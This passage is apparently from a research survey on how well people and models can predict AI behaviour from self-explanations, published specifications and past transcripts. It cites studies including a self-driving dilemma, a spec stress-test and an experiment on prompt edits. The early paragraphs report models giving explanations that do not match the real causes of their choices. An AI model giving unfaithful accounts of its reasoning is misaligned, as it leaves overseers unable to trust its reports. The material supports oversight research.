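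Most of this gain seems to come from having a sensible account of why anyone might give that answer. When the researchers replaced each explanation with one written by a different model that had given the same answer, about nine tenths of the gain remained. For GPT-5 models, for example, the share was 35.9 percent with their own explanations and 31.7 percent with the substitutes. The small difference is evidence that models know something about their own decisions that outsiders don't.

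Explanations also led all five predictors to the wrong answer in 6 to 15 percent of cases, depending on the model. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a self-driving car should continue straight and kill four men, or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, and explained that it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, although a reader who believed the explanation would have expected it to continue.

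### Unusual behaviour is harder to explain

Mayne and colleagues used cases with a few familiar features, such as age or cholesterol. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked instead for behaviour that seemed odd. They ran models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations. Another model then flagged unexpected responses and edited the prompts to test what caused them.

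In one case, Gemma-3-27B explained a short program with a random-number function, and in 26 of 30 attempts it misstated which numbers the function could return. The function's two inputs were named "max" and "min", which suggest the limits of a range, but the program used them differently. When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the error occurred only once in 30 attempts. A good explanation of the error would let a reader predict that renaming the inputs affects how often it occurs.

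The predictors, again language models, read a conversation and judged whether a particular edit to the prompt would change how often the behaviour occurred. Explanations from the models under study did not help any of the five predictors, which ranged from a fairly small model to Claude Opus 4.8. Karvonen and colleagues then used the results of earlier investigations to train two models to explain their own behaviour. The new explanations helped the weaker predictors, but their specific, confident claims were often wrong and misled the stronger ones.

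Karvonen and colleagues suggest that their results differ from those of Mayne and colleagues because the two studies used different kinds of task. A model asked about heart disease can mention chest pain and be roughly right, but one asked about a strange error may give an equally reasonable explanation that has nothing to do with the cause. This is a problem for overseers, who need explanations most when a model behaves unexpectedly. GPT-4 had the same weakness when it described agents in the simulated search for disaster victims, where it assumed they were following the obvious strategy and missed the unusual one.

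Training worked better when models only had to predict. Models trained to answer "yes" or "no" to whether a given edit would change their behaviour became much better at it, including for prompts unlike those in training. However, a different model trained on the same data predicted their behaviour just as well, so the improvement probably came from the data and not from inside knowledge.

### Are language models good substitutes for human readers?

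Results from model predictors may not apply to people. In the study by Hong and Roth, two language models also made predictions, and explanations raised their accuracy by about 15 and 31 percentage points, compared with 2 points for people. The comparison isn't exact, because the models' averages cover explanations from three systems and people saw only GPT-4's. The models could also decline to guess, so part of their gain may come from guessing more often. But on the questions that people answered, a model's predictions matched theirs only about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for two coin flips.

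Chen and colleagues found closer agreement in 2023, when GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another. Their participants only had to work out what an explanation implied, while Hong and Roth's had to predict GPT-4's actual answers and could draw on their own sense of how it behaves.

Language models can also predict well without using the explanation. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, had language models predict how a simpler program would classify texts, for example by topic or emotion. They selected the texts so that the program was wrong on half of them, which means a predictor that always gave the correct class would score 50 percent. On several sets of texts, the models scored above 70 percent when they knew only the names of the classes and had seen no explanation or examples of the program's decisions. Apparently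 they classified the texts themselves and made many of the same mistakes as the program.

The researchers then replaced the class names with labels such as "Class_1", so that predictors would need the explanations. But the best explanation was now one that revealed which class each label stood for, even though it contained no information about how the program decides.

These problems don't invalidate the results of Mayne and colleagues, who measured the improvement over predictions made without the explanation, but they make it risky to assume that people would improve by the same amount. A person may lack the knowledge that lets a model use an explanation, or may pay more attention to how convincing it sounds. When the predictor is a model, style can matter less than content. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) reports that quoting the sentence that most influenced a model's answer,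 in a fixed template, helped a predictor substantially more than some explanations that were more fluent.

### Rules that describe intended behaviour

Some developers publish the rules they want their models to follow. OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution. Both are much broader than the three rules for the delivery robot because they have to cover almost any request a person might type.

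Published rules also differ from the rule summaries in earlier experiments because they state intended behaviour, not observed behaviour. An engineer who summarises the delivery robot describes what it has been seen to do, whereas a developer writes a specification of what the model should do and then uses it in training. That training may not fully succeed, so a reader who understands the specification perfectly can still be wrong if they treat it as a description of the model. The specification also may not cover a particular request, or may give contradictory guidance about it.

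Suppose a language model manages the delivery robot's jobs, and its developer has published two principles, which are to follow the office manager's instructions and to protect the privacy of staff. The manager asks for a list of everyone who has received a parcel from a medical clinic. Each principle is clear, but they conflict in this case. Someone who has read both can foresee the conflict but not how the model will resolve it. One past answer to a similar request might be more useful than either principle.

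Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, generated many requests of this kind. They randomly paired values from a list of more than 3,000, such as "business optimization", and had language models write requests in which the two values conflict. In one, a user wants a paragraph for a board meeting that states, without caveats, that moving to cloud computing will definitely halve the company's costs. A model can do as the user asks or point out that the claim may be false.

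Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered each request. Another model scored how strongly each answer favoured each value, from 0 (extremely opposed) to 6 (extremely in favour). The researchers counted a disagreement as high if the standard deviation of the scores for either value was at least 1.5, as when six answers scored 5 and the other six scored 2. Of about 300,000 varied requests, more than 70,000 produced substantial disagreement across most of the models.

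Models from different companies follow different documents, so we should expect some disagreement. A better test of a published document is whether models that share it behave alike. Zhang and colleagues tested five OpenAI models' answers against the Model Spec. Three language models read the document and judged by majority vote whether each answer complied. An answer failed if they judged it non-compliant or ambiguous.

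| Requests (1,000 of each kind) | All five models passed | At least one failed | All five failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random requests with conflicting values | 76.1% | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among the twelve models | 39.3% | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the five OpenAI models | 17.9% | 82.1% | 5.1% |

Part of this pattern follows from the method, because five answers that differ widely are more likely to include at least one that breaks a rule. The last column is more informative. All five answers failed nearly five times as often on these requests as on random ones, even though a wide range of answers should make it more likely that at least one is acceptable. When the researchers read these cases, they found contradictory principles and ambiguous wording.

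Answers can be just as difficult for an overseer to predict on requests where every model passed. The researchers found that very different answers to the same request all complied with the Model Spec. An overseer who correctly predicts that the model will comply with the spec still doesn't know whether it will write the paragraph about cloud computing, add a warning or refuse.

The judges also disagreed about what the document requires. Any two gave the same verdict about 70 percent of the time, and they sometimes interpreted the same principle in fundamentally different ways. Two human readers might disagree in the same way, though the study didn't test this. The researchers designed the requests to be difficult, so these figures don't show how often the Model Spec fails to settle an ordinary request. It probably predicts behaviour well when only one principle applies.

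Where the rules left room for interpretation, the models had consistent habits. Claude models tended to put ethical responsibility first, Gemini models emphasised emotional depth, and OpenAI's models and Grok favoured efficiency. A person could learn these habits from past answers and use them to predict how a model resolves conflicts that its published rules leave open.

### Giving people the rules, the transcripts or both

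Zhang and colleagues did not ask people to predict anything, so their results only suggest where readers of a published document would go wrong. A direct test would give one group the document, a second group a set of past conversations, a third group both, and a fourth group neither. Everyone would predict the model's responses to new requests and state their confidence in each prediction. The fourth group would be essential because people can guess many of a language model's answers from common sense, as the predictors in Poché and colleagues' study could.

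The test should also include requests where the published principles conflict and requests where the model is known to behave unexpectedly. A random sample would contain few of either, just as a random set of clips often misses rare failures.

The researchers would have to decide what counts as a correct prediction. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives the example of a model explaining that a news summary should include the key event. A reader can predict that its summary of an article about the opening of the Paris Olympics will mention the ceremony, but not the exact words. For the clinic request, people could choose between a few types of response, such as providing the list, asking for a reason or refusing.

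A language model may also respond differently each time it receives the same request. If it provides the list in 21 of 30 attempts, a reader who gives a 70 percent chance of that response has predicted it as well as anyone could. Their Brier score would still be 0.21, because no one can foresee which attempts will end in a refusal.
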